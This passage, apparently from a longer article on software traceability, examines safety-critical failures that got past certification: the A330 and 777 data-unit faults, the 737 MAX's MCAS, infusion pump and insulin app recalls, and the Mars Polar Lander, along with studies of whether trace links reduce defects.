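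Airbus introduced the weakness while fixing another problem. The computers originally used the same method as those on the smaller A320, which had no holding period. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the method for the A330 and A340, then assessed the new version and tested it. The tests covered the situation that had prompted the redesign and checked that the change had not broken anything else. Engineers also considered failures of a single data unit, including spikes, and concluded that the new method could cope with all of them. They knew that spikes happened, but in their experience there were very few on any one flight. The supplier's analysis of how the data unit could fail did not include repeated spikes that the unit would pass on as valid data.

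The regulators probably never discussed the change. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not usually look closely at this kind of redesign unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem, and that companies generally presented only the final design.

The bureau doubted that a better requirement would have helped. Airbus had required the aircraft to behave acceptably if one of the three angles kept rising or falling. A broader requirement covering every failure of a single unit might have led to no extra work, since Airbus already believed that its method met it. A requirement about repeated spikes would probably have been more effective, but realistically only somebody who already knew of the problem would have written it. The bureau therefore preferred to treat the case more as a failure of the safety assessment and other design checks than of the requirements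 alone. It thought that engineers could probably have found the weakness by working through every type of input in every mode of operation, especially when the method switches between modes. That would be hard for a whole flight control system but reasonable for a change to a small part.

Even with the weakness, the aircraft stayed within its certification limits. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours, which is below the limit of 10 for a hazardous condition. Airbus had set a stricter target of one per billion hours. The observed rate was about 36 times that, though a single event is weak evidence for any rate.

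The evidence that traceability was complete is indirect but fairly strong. Airbus developed the software to the highest level of DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the standard. It wrote the functional requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the code from them automatically, which should have made the links between requirements and code unusually reliable. Airbus developed later revisions to Level A of DO-178B, and they still contained the weakness.

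Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected data unit if the same fault appeared. The fault recurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, and the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds. Airbus later redesigned the method so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it (ATSB, 2011). Nobody has established what triggered the spikes.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

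On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through 38,000 feet when its displays showed warnings that it was close to flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle added power and the aircraft pitched up again. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

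The 777 had one main data unit with six accelerometers, which measure changes in the aircraft's motion. The unit could lose an accelerometer and keep working, provided that its software used data only from those in working order. In ATSB's *In-flight upset event* (2007), the bureau reconstructed how the software came to break this rule:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to produce falsely high readings. The software stopped using it.
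2. The unit lost power and restarted, as it did whenever somebody shut down the aircraft's electrical system. The maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the software did not check that record when it started up.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software stopped using that one and went back to using accelerometer 5.

About a second later the aircraft pitched up. Other data units of the same type on 777s had lost two accelerometers on four occasions without harm. Most accelerometers fail by reading zero, but this one failed by reading high.

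The broken part had stayed in service for four years because the design allowed it to. Boeing told the bureau that a unit in this condition still had enough working parts to meet its performance requirements, so airlines decided on economic grounds when to replace it. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) uses the flight to examine failure masking, in which a system copes with a fault so well that people stop noticing it.

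Boeing and the unit's manufacturer had checked every feature of the unit's navigation software during certification, but none of their tests combined an accelerometer that failed high, a restart and another large accelerometer failure. The bureau found that the testing was limited to the original specification, which did not mention this combination. Every requirement could therefore have had a passing test.

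The error had been in the software from the start, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress its effects. For version 4, released in December 1998, the manufacturer revised those functions to make the unit easier to repair in the workshop, and this exposed the error again. No trace link could have shown the engineers that they were removing a protection, because nobody knew the functions protected against anything.

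The upset would have been worse if the flight computers had not compared the data unit's accelerations with those from a backup unit and limited the effect of extreme values. Analysis and testing during development had indicated that the data unit could not produce such values, so Boeing considered the comparison unnecessary but kept it. An engineer who traced this function backwards would have reached a hazard that the analysts had already ruled out, and might have deleted the function as code with no purpose.

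As with the A330, complete traceability is inferred from the approval. The manufacturer developed the software under DO-178A and also followed changes that were then being incorporated into DO-178B. The bureau concluded that the software met the certification standard of its time.

Four weeks after the flight, the FAA ordered every 777 operator to go back to version 3. The manufacturer then wrote version 8, which removed the error. This time the tests included making several internal parts fail and then restarting the unit.

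### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

When Rushby reviewed aircraft software in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and the crashes killed 346 people.

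Both 737 MAX crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the MAX's engines led Boeing to add MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software responded to the reading as Boeing had specified, so these were software errors only if the term includes bad requirements.

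#### A small function that grew

The FAA set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. A former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board led the panel's 28 members, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

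Boeing first needed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. During flight testing, it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6° to 2.5°. Boeing also dropped the original condition that MCAS activate only at high acceleration. As AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes, a single sensor could now trigger a more powerful system.

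The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment or the system safety assessment as the design changed, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the design assumptions after those changes. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough whether they suited the MAX.

#### The hazard assessment and the four-second pilot

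Boeing had considered the effects of MCAS activating when it should not. It rated them as major in normal flight and hazardous in the less usual conditions near the edges of the aircraft's operating range. The limit for a hazardous condition was once in 10 million flight hours. To show that MCAS met this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the fault by one in 1,000, the probability that the aircraft would be in those less usual conditions at the time. By this calculation, a fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours would meet the limit. The panel observed that this was not standard industry practice. In its view, the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was never meant to support a failure probability.

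Both ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, or about 1.1° in four seconds. Boeing assumed pilots could overcome that much movement, but MCAS could reach its full 2.5° in about nine seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. Congressional investigators made the record of the session public in 2020.

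The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second part appears in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. Airline pilots in a NASA study took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even for faults they expected. The Lion Air crew had no warning, and several other alerts went off at the same time. After each MCAS activation, they could raise the nose with the electric trim switches, but the system then reset and pushed it down again, more than 20 times.

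Boeing made a similar assumption in another certification test, which checked whether pilots could control the aircraft after the stabiliser had moved for three seconds. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2° per second, which moves it 0.6° in that time. At MCAS's rate, the stabiliser would have moved 0.8°.

In its final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The committee also found that, because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, Boeing had considered it appropriate for MCAS to rely on one sensor, and that this had met all the certification requirements. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack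 sensor, but the design was not changed.

The evidence about tracing is weaker for MCAS than for the A330 or the 777. Approval suggests that the links existed, but it is unknown whether the matrix was complete. The panel found the documentation so extensive and fragmented that it was "difficult to assess whether compliance was fully demonstrated". If the assessments were out of date, some links may well have led to descriptions of the earlier, weaker MCAS.

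#### Who knew about MCAS

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the agency authorises a company to use its own employees to approve designs and determine whether they comply with regulations on the agency's behalf. An FAA office in the Seattle area supervised Boeing's unit and also handled the approvals that the agency had kept.

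Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the panel concluded that even a high level of it need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA office may have been short of staff, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also heard of signs that Boeing's delegates were under undue pressure.

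These delegates were in a position to understand MCAS, but the FAA received what they knew only in pieces. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew about the low-speed extension, while key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. In a 2021 report, the inspector general concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* has sections on conflicts of interest, "Fragmented Oversight of MCAS" and "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

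Pilots knew even less about MCAS. During certification, a reference to it was removed from the draft operating manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that evaluated pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

Accounts differ on how much of this was concealment and how much was disorganisation. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) said the panel had found that Boeing withheld key information. The panel's own account puts more weight on information that went to separate groups, none of which could see the whole. Later evidence supports both explanations. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the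 other.

The panel believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on the new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, which the pilots move with the control column. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible. A reviewer who saw only the early version of MCAS had little reason to ask whether the stabiliser could do this.

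#### The alert that did not meet its requirement

The same aircraft also had an ordinary fault of the kind that tracing is meant to catch. Boeing's requirements for the MAX included an "AOA Disagree" alert as standard on every aircraft, as on the previous 737. The alert warns pilots when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differ substantially. But the supplier's display software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Most airlines had not, so the alert did not work on roughly four-fifths of the aircraft.

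Here the software failed to meet a correct requirement. Testing the displays with two different angles on an aircraft without the gauge would have revealed the fault, because the alert would not have appeared. Either the requirement had no test, or the test used a display with the gauge switched on. In the second case, the test would have passed and the matrix would have looked complete. Boeing has not published the records that would show which happened.

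Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers had found the discrepancy in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It said it had reviewed the problem and decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the correction could wait for the next planned display software update. It also said that senior managers learned of the problem only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing told the FAA in November 2018. The FAA also rated the risk as low, but said that earlier communication with the airlines would have helped to reduce confusion.

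The alert could not have stopped MCAS, but it might have prevented the Lion Air crash by pointing to the miscalibrated sensor when the aircraft flew the night before. Because the alert never appeared, that crew could not report it, and maintenance staff lacked a clue to the fault. The Indonesian investigators therefore listed the missing alert as a contributing factor.

MCAS and the alert were in the same aircraft and went through the same approval. Once Boeing's engineers compared the alert with its requirement, they could see that the alert was wrong. They would have found no discrepancy by checking MCAS the same way, because its requirement allowed one sensor to command the stabiliser.

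#### What Boeing, the FAA and Congress changed

In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the company had designed and certified MCAS by its standard process. In October he told a Senate committee that Boeing had made mistakes. Both statements can be true if the standard process was part of the problem. The FAA at first defended its certification work by saying it had followed normal procedures, but later accepted the inspector general's recommendations for changing them.

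The aircraft stayed on the ground for 20 months. The first three safety issues in the FAA's posted summary of its review (2022) are the single sensor, the repeated commands after each reset, and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing changed all three. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5°. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA also required a working AOA Disagree alert on every MAX before it could fly again.

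Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will respond. Large manufacturers must also run a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing risks across the company.

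These rules address assumptions and who is told about them, so they would have applied directly to MCAS. They would have helped less with the A330 or the 777, because those weaknesses did not come from assumptions about how quickly pilots react. Airbus could also have told regulators everything it knew about its filter without mentioning spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The technical rules took longer to change. The panel had complained that delays in updating the FAA's main regulation on system safety allowed companies to work from "geriatric guidance". The FAA issued the updated regulation in August 2024, nearly six years after the Lion Air crash.

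## What went wrong in medical devices that had passed software review?

Outsiders know much less about failures of medical software than about failures of aircraft software. Companies and their auditors rarely publish audits against IEC 62304. In the United States, a manufacturer sends its traceability analysis to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as part of its application to sell the device. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) explains that the rules generally bar the agency from releasing trade secrets or confidential commercial information in these applications. That leaves outsiders with the agency's instructions to applicants, short summaries of its decisions, warning letters and recall notices. A recall notice describes the fault and usually gives the number of devices, but it doesn't include the manufacturer's traceability matrix. Any statement below about what a row of a matrix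 contained is therefore an inference.

### What the FDA asked to see

The insulin pumps and apps discussed below reached the market through 510(k) notifications, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA has changed its guidance on what software information to include twice since 1998.

| Date of submission | Devices covered by the request for tracing | What the trace should connect |
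|---|---|---|
| May 1998 to May 2005 | Those whose software could injure somebody | Requirements, design, hazards and validation |
| May 2005 to June 2023 | All devices with software | Requirements, design, hazards, controls and tests |
| Since June 2023 | All devices with software | Each hazard, its control, and the requirement and tests for that control |

FDA (1998) compared the traceability analysis to a map that helps reviewers find information. The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) extended the analysis to devices whose software was unlikely to hurt anyone, and noted that it is commonly a matrix. The FDA's June 2023 guidance gave an example that traces a numbered hazard to a software requirement, then to a design specification, and then to tests of the code unit, the integrated software and the whole system.

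None of this guidance is binding, so a clearance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the FDA received a traceability analysis. Some types of device also have binding rules. For software that adjusts insulin doses automatically, the regulation reproduced in Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Pediatric* requires "a traceability analysis demonstrating that all hazards are adequately controlled".

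The 2023 guidance suggests that manufacturers can verify that a control reduces risk by tracing the hazard to the verified control. This works only if the linked test measures whether the risk fell. The invented pump's air test didn't measure this because it used a simulated signal.

The FDA doesn't require manufacturers to follow IEC 62304. Under the 2023 guidance, a manufacturer may declare that it conforms to certain parts of the standard instead of describing how it develops and maintains its software. The manufacturer still has to submit its risk assessment, software requirements and test reports. Outsiders can tell whether the manufacturer of a cleared device followed the standard only if the manufacturer or the FDA has said so.

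### Infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps in these five years, according to its *White Paper* (2010). Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) noted that they included more than 500 deaths. A report doesn't establish that the pump caused the harm, and the agency acknowledged that user error may have caused some of the events.

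Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls over the same period. The FDA put 14 in Class I, which means there is a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm or death. It put another 70 in Class II, which covers temporary or reversible harm and serious harm that is unlikely.

The most common problems involved software, the user interface, and mechanical or electrical parts. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, while others sounded one for no reason. On one pump, a fault called "key bounce" occasionally made a single press register as several, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. A check against the drug's maximum rate, like the one in the last row of the invented pump's matrix, would catch this only if 100 was above the maximum.

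The FDA also described screens that didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, the same problem as in the earlier hypothetical pump example.

It is unknown whether these pumps had complete traceability. The FDA treated infusion pumps as devices of major concern, so its guidance called for tracing in any application from May 1998 on. But the white paper doesn't identify the pumps, and some may have reached the market before then.

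The agency concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering, and that dealing with them case by case had not worked. Medical Device Network reported that on 30 April 2010, days after announcing these conclusions, the agency told Baxter to recall and destroy all 200,000 Colleague pumps in use in the US, after the company had failed for years to correct serious problems.

### The FDA's request for safety assurance cases

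In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking pump makers for a safety assurance case, its name for a safety case, and it issued the final version in December 2014. In a 2014 statement, the agency said that manufacturers who modified a pump typically analysed the effect on the part they had changed. It hoped that revising an assurance case, which covers the whole device, would draw attention to effects elsewhere. The manufacturer would also have to explain why the pump was safe enough, which a reviewer would otherwise have to work out from separate documents.

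In the final guidance, the FDA asked for claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For key bounce, the claim might be that one press always enters one digit, and the evidence might be tests of the keypad. The argument would have to explain why those tests are enough, even for a keypad worn by years of use. A matrix would link the requirement to the tests without this explanation.

The guidance named four broad hazards: delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination and physical injury. Eight tables listed possible causes, among them a depleted battery, a user who strikes a key twice and a failure in the software or circuit meant to prevent key bounce. The FDA presented these as examples and told manufacturers to look for more, using customer complaints, recall databases and published work on similar pumps.

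Based on its experience reviewing assurance cases, the FDA also recommended a separate argument that the hazard analysis was complete. It described traceability as useful for the narrower purpose of showing that "all identified hazardous situations have at least one corresponding control". The FDA therefore treated the completeness of the links and of the hazard list as separate matters, each needing its own evidence. The agency said it would also compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use, which gives reviewers a way to notice hazards the manufacturer left out.

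The guidance also covers what to do after finding a mistake. In the slides *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, FDA reviewer Chapman (2015) highlights the guidance's example of an off-by-one error in an array, where a program reads the item next to the one it should. The manufacturer should correct that array and provide evidence that it checked every other array for the same error.

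#### Did the assurance cases help?

There is little public evidence either way. Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported in August 2010 that the first attempts at assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful. The FDA then ran a trial of assurance cases before completing its guidance.

Manufacturers found assurance cases expensive to write. The FDA estimated that each case would take 112 hours and cost $7,280. One commenter estimated 560 hours even for an experienced team, or about 10 hours for each of 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another surveyed pump makers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months and went as high as 36. The FDA kept its estimate, partly because much of the effort went into identifying hazards and finding ways to control them, which manufacturers already had to do. That is a reasonable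 way to count the hours, but if writing an assurance case made some companies search for hazards more thoroughly than before, the extra work may have been the main benefit.

The FDA says on its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page that it carried out the actions it had planned, which were to set additional requirements, help manufacturers improve their pumps and make users more aware of the risks. Completing these actions doesn't show that injuries fell. In 2014 the FDA said it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results of the assurance cases, so outsiders can't check whether pumps with better cases had fewer recalls.

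### How many recalls come from software?

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, or 7.7%. In 192 of the 242, or 79%, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing software that was already on the market. In its 2005 guidance, the FDA said it believed that most software problems in the field, including recalls, involved software that the manufacturer had revised since the agency's review. Some of the revisions implicated in recalls had not needed a new review.

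Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, counted 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and classified 1,210 of them, about 23%, as computer-related. Software caused 778 of those, or about 15% of all recalls. That is nearly double the 1990s share, but the earlier study may have classified recalls differently, and devices also came to contain more software.

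It is harder to say how many recalls come from bad requirements, because the FDA's database assigns each recall a broad cause, such as "software design". That label could cover a hazard that nobody listed, a requirement with the wrong number or a programmer's mistake.

### Four recalls of insulin pump apps

An insulin pump delivers insulin steadily, plus extra doses, called boluses, usually at meals. Many people now control their pumps from a phone. The table shows four recalls of pump apps. The manufacturers corrected the apps with software updates.

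| App | Recall began | Fault | Number affected | Reported injuries | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 for Android | November 2023 | Ignored a decimal point typed first | 28,919 devices | 2 | I |
| t:connect for iPhone | March 2024 | Drained the pump's battery | 85,863 apps | 224 | I |
| Omnipod 5 for iPhone | May 2025 | Ignored a comma used as a decimal point | 122,823 downloads | Not stated | II |
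| Omnipod 5 for iPhone | September 2025 | Could enter a digit twice | 174,013 units | Not stated | II |

The FDA's request for assurance cases did not apply to these pumps, which fall under a different regulation from the pumps in the 2014 guidance.

The next table reconstructs, for each fault, a matrix row that might have caught it. The last column is a judgement based on public evidence, since the manufacturers' matrices are confidential.

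| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Most likely problem with the real matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| App reads .2 units as 2 | Treat .2 and 0.2 as the same dose | Type .2, .20 and .05 on every dose screen | Badly tested |
| App drains the pump's battery and insulin stops | Limit the app's contact with the pump, even after a crash | Crash the app repeatedly overnight and measure the pump's battery | Cause absent |
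| App reads 0,1 units as 1 | Accept the decimal mark of the phone's chosen region, or refuse to take a dose | Repeat every dose test with the phone set to a region that uses commas | Row absent |
| App enters one digit twice | Enter one digit for each press | Type doses while using the phone's magnifier and other aids | Badly tested |

#### The missing decimal point

Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5, distributed the faulty Android versions from April 2023. If a user changed a bolus to less than one unit and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored the point. According to FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20. The user could receive 10 to 100 times the intended dose, and a large overdose of insulin can be fatal.

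The Omnipod 5 app displayed the wrong dose before delivery and asked the user to confirm it. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024) includes instructions stressing that the app always delivers the amount users confirm. Insulet had therefore probably listed a wrongly entered dose as a general hazard, with the confirmation screen as a control. A test could show that the screen displayed the dose the pump would deliver, but not whether a tired user would notice that it read 2 instead of 0.2.

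A maximum dose would not have reliably caught the error either. The pump's 30-unit bolus limit would stop ".35" read as 35 but not ".20" read as 20. At the pump's top speed of 1.5 units a minute, 20 units take about 13 minutes, so the user has some time to notice and cancel.

A software revision probably introduced the fault. Insulet told customers in its *Medical Device Correction* (2023) that the controllers it supplied ran version 1.0.91 and did not have the problem. The recalled versions started at 1.1. The fault is unlikely to be specific to phones, since the FDA's database lists software for European controllers among the recalled products.

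Typing ".2" into the revised app during testing would have exposed the fault. The older version may have handled ".2" correctly because of a written requirement, or only because of how somebody had programmed it. Without a written requirement, the matrix would have listed no test to repeat after the change.

The FDA received the application for the original pump in December 2020 and cleared the pump in January 2022, under the 2005 guidance, so it is reasonable to infer that the software in that application had complete traceability. It is unknown whether the later, faulty versions did.

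#### The drained battery

Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that works with its t:slim X2 insulin pump, on 12 February 2024. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could repeatedly crash and be restarted by the phone's operating system, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. When the pump shut down, insulin delivery stopped, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. By 15 April, the FDA had 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths.

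Tandem had almost certainly considered a flat battery, because the pump already had a low-battery alert, but it had probably missed this particular cause. Restarting a crashed app and reconnecting to the pump are each normally helpful, but together they emptied the battery. Faster drain also gives the user less time to respond to an alert that sounds at a fixed level of charge, so an alert that leaves plenty of time in a normal test may leave too little at night with the app restarting.

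The first correction did not fully work. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) reports that Tandem told users in August that some were still having the problem with version 2.7.1. Tandem released version 2.8.2 later that month, and in October it told users to delete and reinstall that version. The FDA recorded the cause as "Software Design Change", which fits the agency's earlier finding about revised software.

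According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203234*, the FDA had cleared the pump and app in February 2022 on an application from November 2020. The 2005 guidance applied, so the inference about traceability is the same as for the original Omnipod 5. That inference doesn't cover version 2.7, which came out two years after the clearance. It is also unknown whether Tandem followed IEC 62304.

#### The comma and the doubled digit

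The Omnipod 5 iPhone app is the strongest of these cases because its maker, Insulet, publicly stated which standards it followed. In the summary that accompanies the clearance letter from FDA (2023), Insulet said it had tested the software in accordance with IEC 62304, managed risk under ISO 14971, and prepared its software documents under the FDA's 2023 guidance. Complete traceability is still an inference, but it is based on these statements as well as the clearance.

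The FDA cleared the app on 18 October 2023. The same submission covered the Android app, which Insulet said it had not modified for the purpose. Faulty Android versions had been on phones since April, and Insulet began recalling them 20 days after the clearance.

FDA's public *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app's bolus calculator covers the software review in one sentence, which says that the agency reviewed detailed information about the software and found it acceptable.

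In May 2025 Insulet reported another decimal fault. If a user set the phone to a region where people write 0,1 instead of 0.1, the app ignored the comma and could treat a tenth of a unit as a whole one. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) covers every version numbered 1, so the fault was presumably in the software the FDA had reviewed. Insulet sold the app only in the United States, and its letter told users to keep their phones on US settings. The developers had probably assumed US settings without writing that assumption down as a requirement.

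With 60 participants, the user study of the whole Omnipod 5 system for this clearance had little chance of finding the fault. If one American user in 1,000 had a phone set to use commas, the chance that at least one of the 60 did was about 6%. If Insulet supplied the phones, the chance was probably lower.

Insulet had a warning from its own Android recall 18 months earlier. The FDA's advice about off-by-one errors was for a different group of pumps, but Insulet could have applied it to decimal points by checking every way of typing a decimal point in every version of the app.

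The September 2025 recall involved the iPhone's magnifier. If a user held a finger on a number field to enlarge it and pressed a digit at the same time, the app could enter the digit twice. The recall notice, also titled FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), covers every version numbered 2.

A new cause had produced the same effect as the key bounce the FDA had described in 2010. A requirement that one press enters one digit would have been obvious, and a test with ordinary typing would have passed. The pump's 30-unit limit would have stopped an intended bolus of 3 units that became 33, but not 1 unit that became 11 or 2 that became 22.

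## Does traceability make software safer?

All the failures described so far got past approval processes that call for trace links, but tracing may still have prevented others. When a programmer follows a link, finds a mistake and fixes it before release, nobody writes an accident report, so a collection of accidents can't show how many tracing prevented. Experiments and field studies provide better evidence, and the main ones support traceability.

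### Maintenance with and without links

Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, the project scheduler GanttProject and the medical records system iTrust. Half of the tasks came with trace links. The participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the results depended more on whether they knew what to change than on how well they could program.

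Antony, in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, summarises the experiment for a company that sells tracing tools. Each program had four tasks, taken from real bug reports for GanttProject and from differences between older and newer descriptions of what the program should do for iTrust. Participants with links saw them in a separate window, and clicking one opened the right file and highlighted the relevant code. A solution counted as correct if it would have fixed the bug or produced the desired result, even if the original developers had done it differently. The participants solved 461 tasks.

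| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

The links cut the time spent on maintenance tasks by 24% and raised the share of correct solutions from 50% to 74%. Few changes to the way programmers work have such a large measured effect. Improving maintenance is useful because most of the software recalls the FDA counted in the 1990s came from changes to software already on the market.

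However, every participant started with a written description of what to change, so nobody had to notice a danger that the description left out. If a programmer has to make the infusion pump's blockage alarm respond after one second instead of two, a link leads straight to blockage_alarm, but it doesn't show that the alarm is too quiet for a busy ward.

The result may also overstate the benefit for a team working on its own product, because engineers who wrote the code already know roughly where everything is. The experiment compared having links with having none, so it didn't test what happens when one link in ten is wrong, as in the car project Niu and colleagues studied. One participant complained that the links were sometimes confusing and asked for comments on them, which is close to what Romanski's company provides when it records why two items belong together.

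### Defects in 24 open-source projects

Rempel and Mäder looked for a similar effect in software developed in the ordinary way. According to Mäder's summary in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, they divided 24 medium to large open-source projects into components. For each component, they measured how well the existing links could support particular development activities and compared that measure with the number of defects. Components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects, and the relationship was statistically significant for three of the four activities examined.

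Links were not randomly assigned to components in the open-source study. A maintainer who requires a link for every change probably also requires tests and code review, so their component would have fewer defects even if the links did nothing. The controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which tasks came with links, while the open-source study avoids the experiment's artificial setting. Together, the two studies are good evidence that links help programmers produce software with fewer defects.

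Defects and hazards are different, though. A defect count gives a misaligned button the same weight as a lethal dose, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of or run into.

Missing links can also hinder other safety work. In *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden describe a project with a large telecommunications company that wanted to deal with its software quality problems. The links between requirements and tests turned out to be missing, which held up the work. Without them, a company can't easily measure how many of its requirements its tests cover.

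### The Mars Polar Lander

Neither study involved an accident. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 is the closest example of an accident that careful tracing might have prevented.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, long before landing. Under a high-level requirement quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the computer was not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. The stated purpose was "to protect against premature descent engine thrust termination" if a sensor failed or gave a brief false signal.

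The probable sequence was:

1. The legs unfolded, and at least one sensor gave a false touchdown signal.
2. The software was reading the sensors 100 times a second and needed two touchdown readings in a row. A false signal lasting little more than a hundredth of a second could satisfy that rule, and the software stored the result.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensor data, found the stored touchdown and stopped the engines.
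4. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour.

According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a review board found compelling evidence for this explanation but had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes.

The protection was lost between two layers of requirements. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) found that no software requirement covered clearing false signals from before the 40-metre point. According to Dr. Dobb's, the requirement the programmers worked from didn't describe the signals, so they failed to account for them properly. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that none of the test plans included a check that the lander could withstand such signals. A system test that unfolded the legs might have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The lander's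 team corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the leg test.

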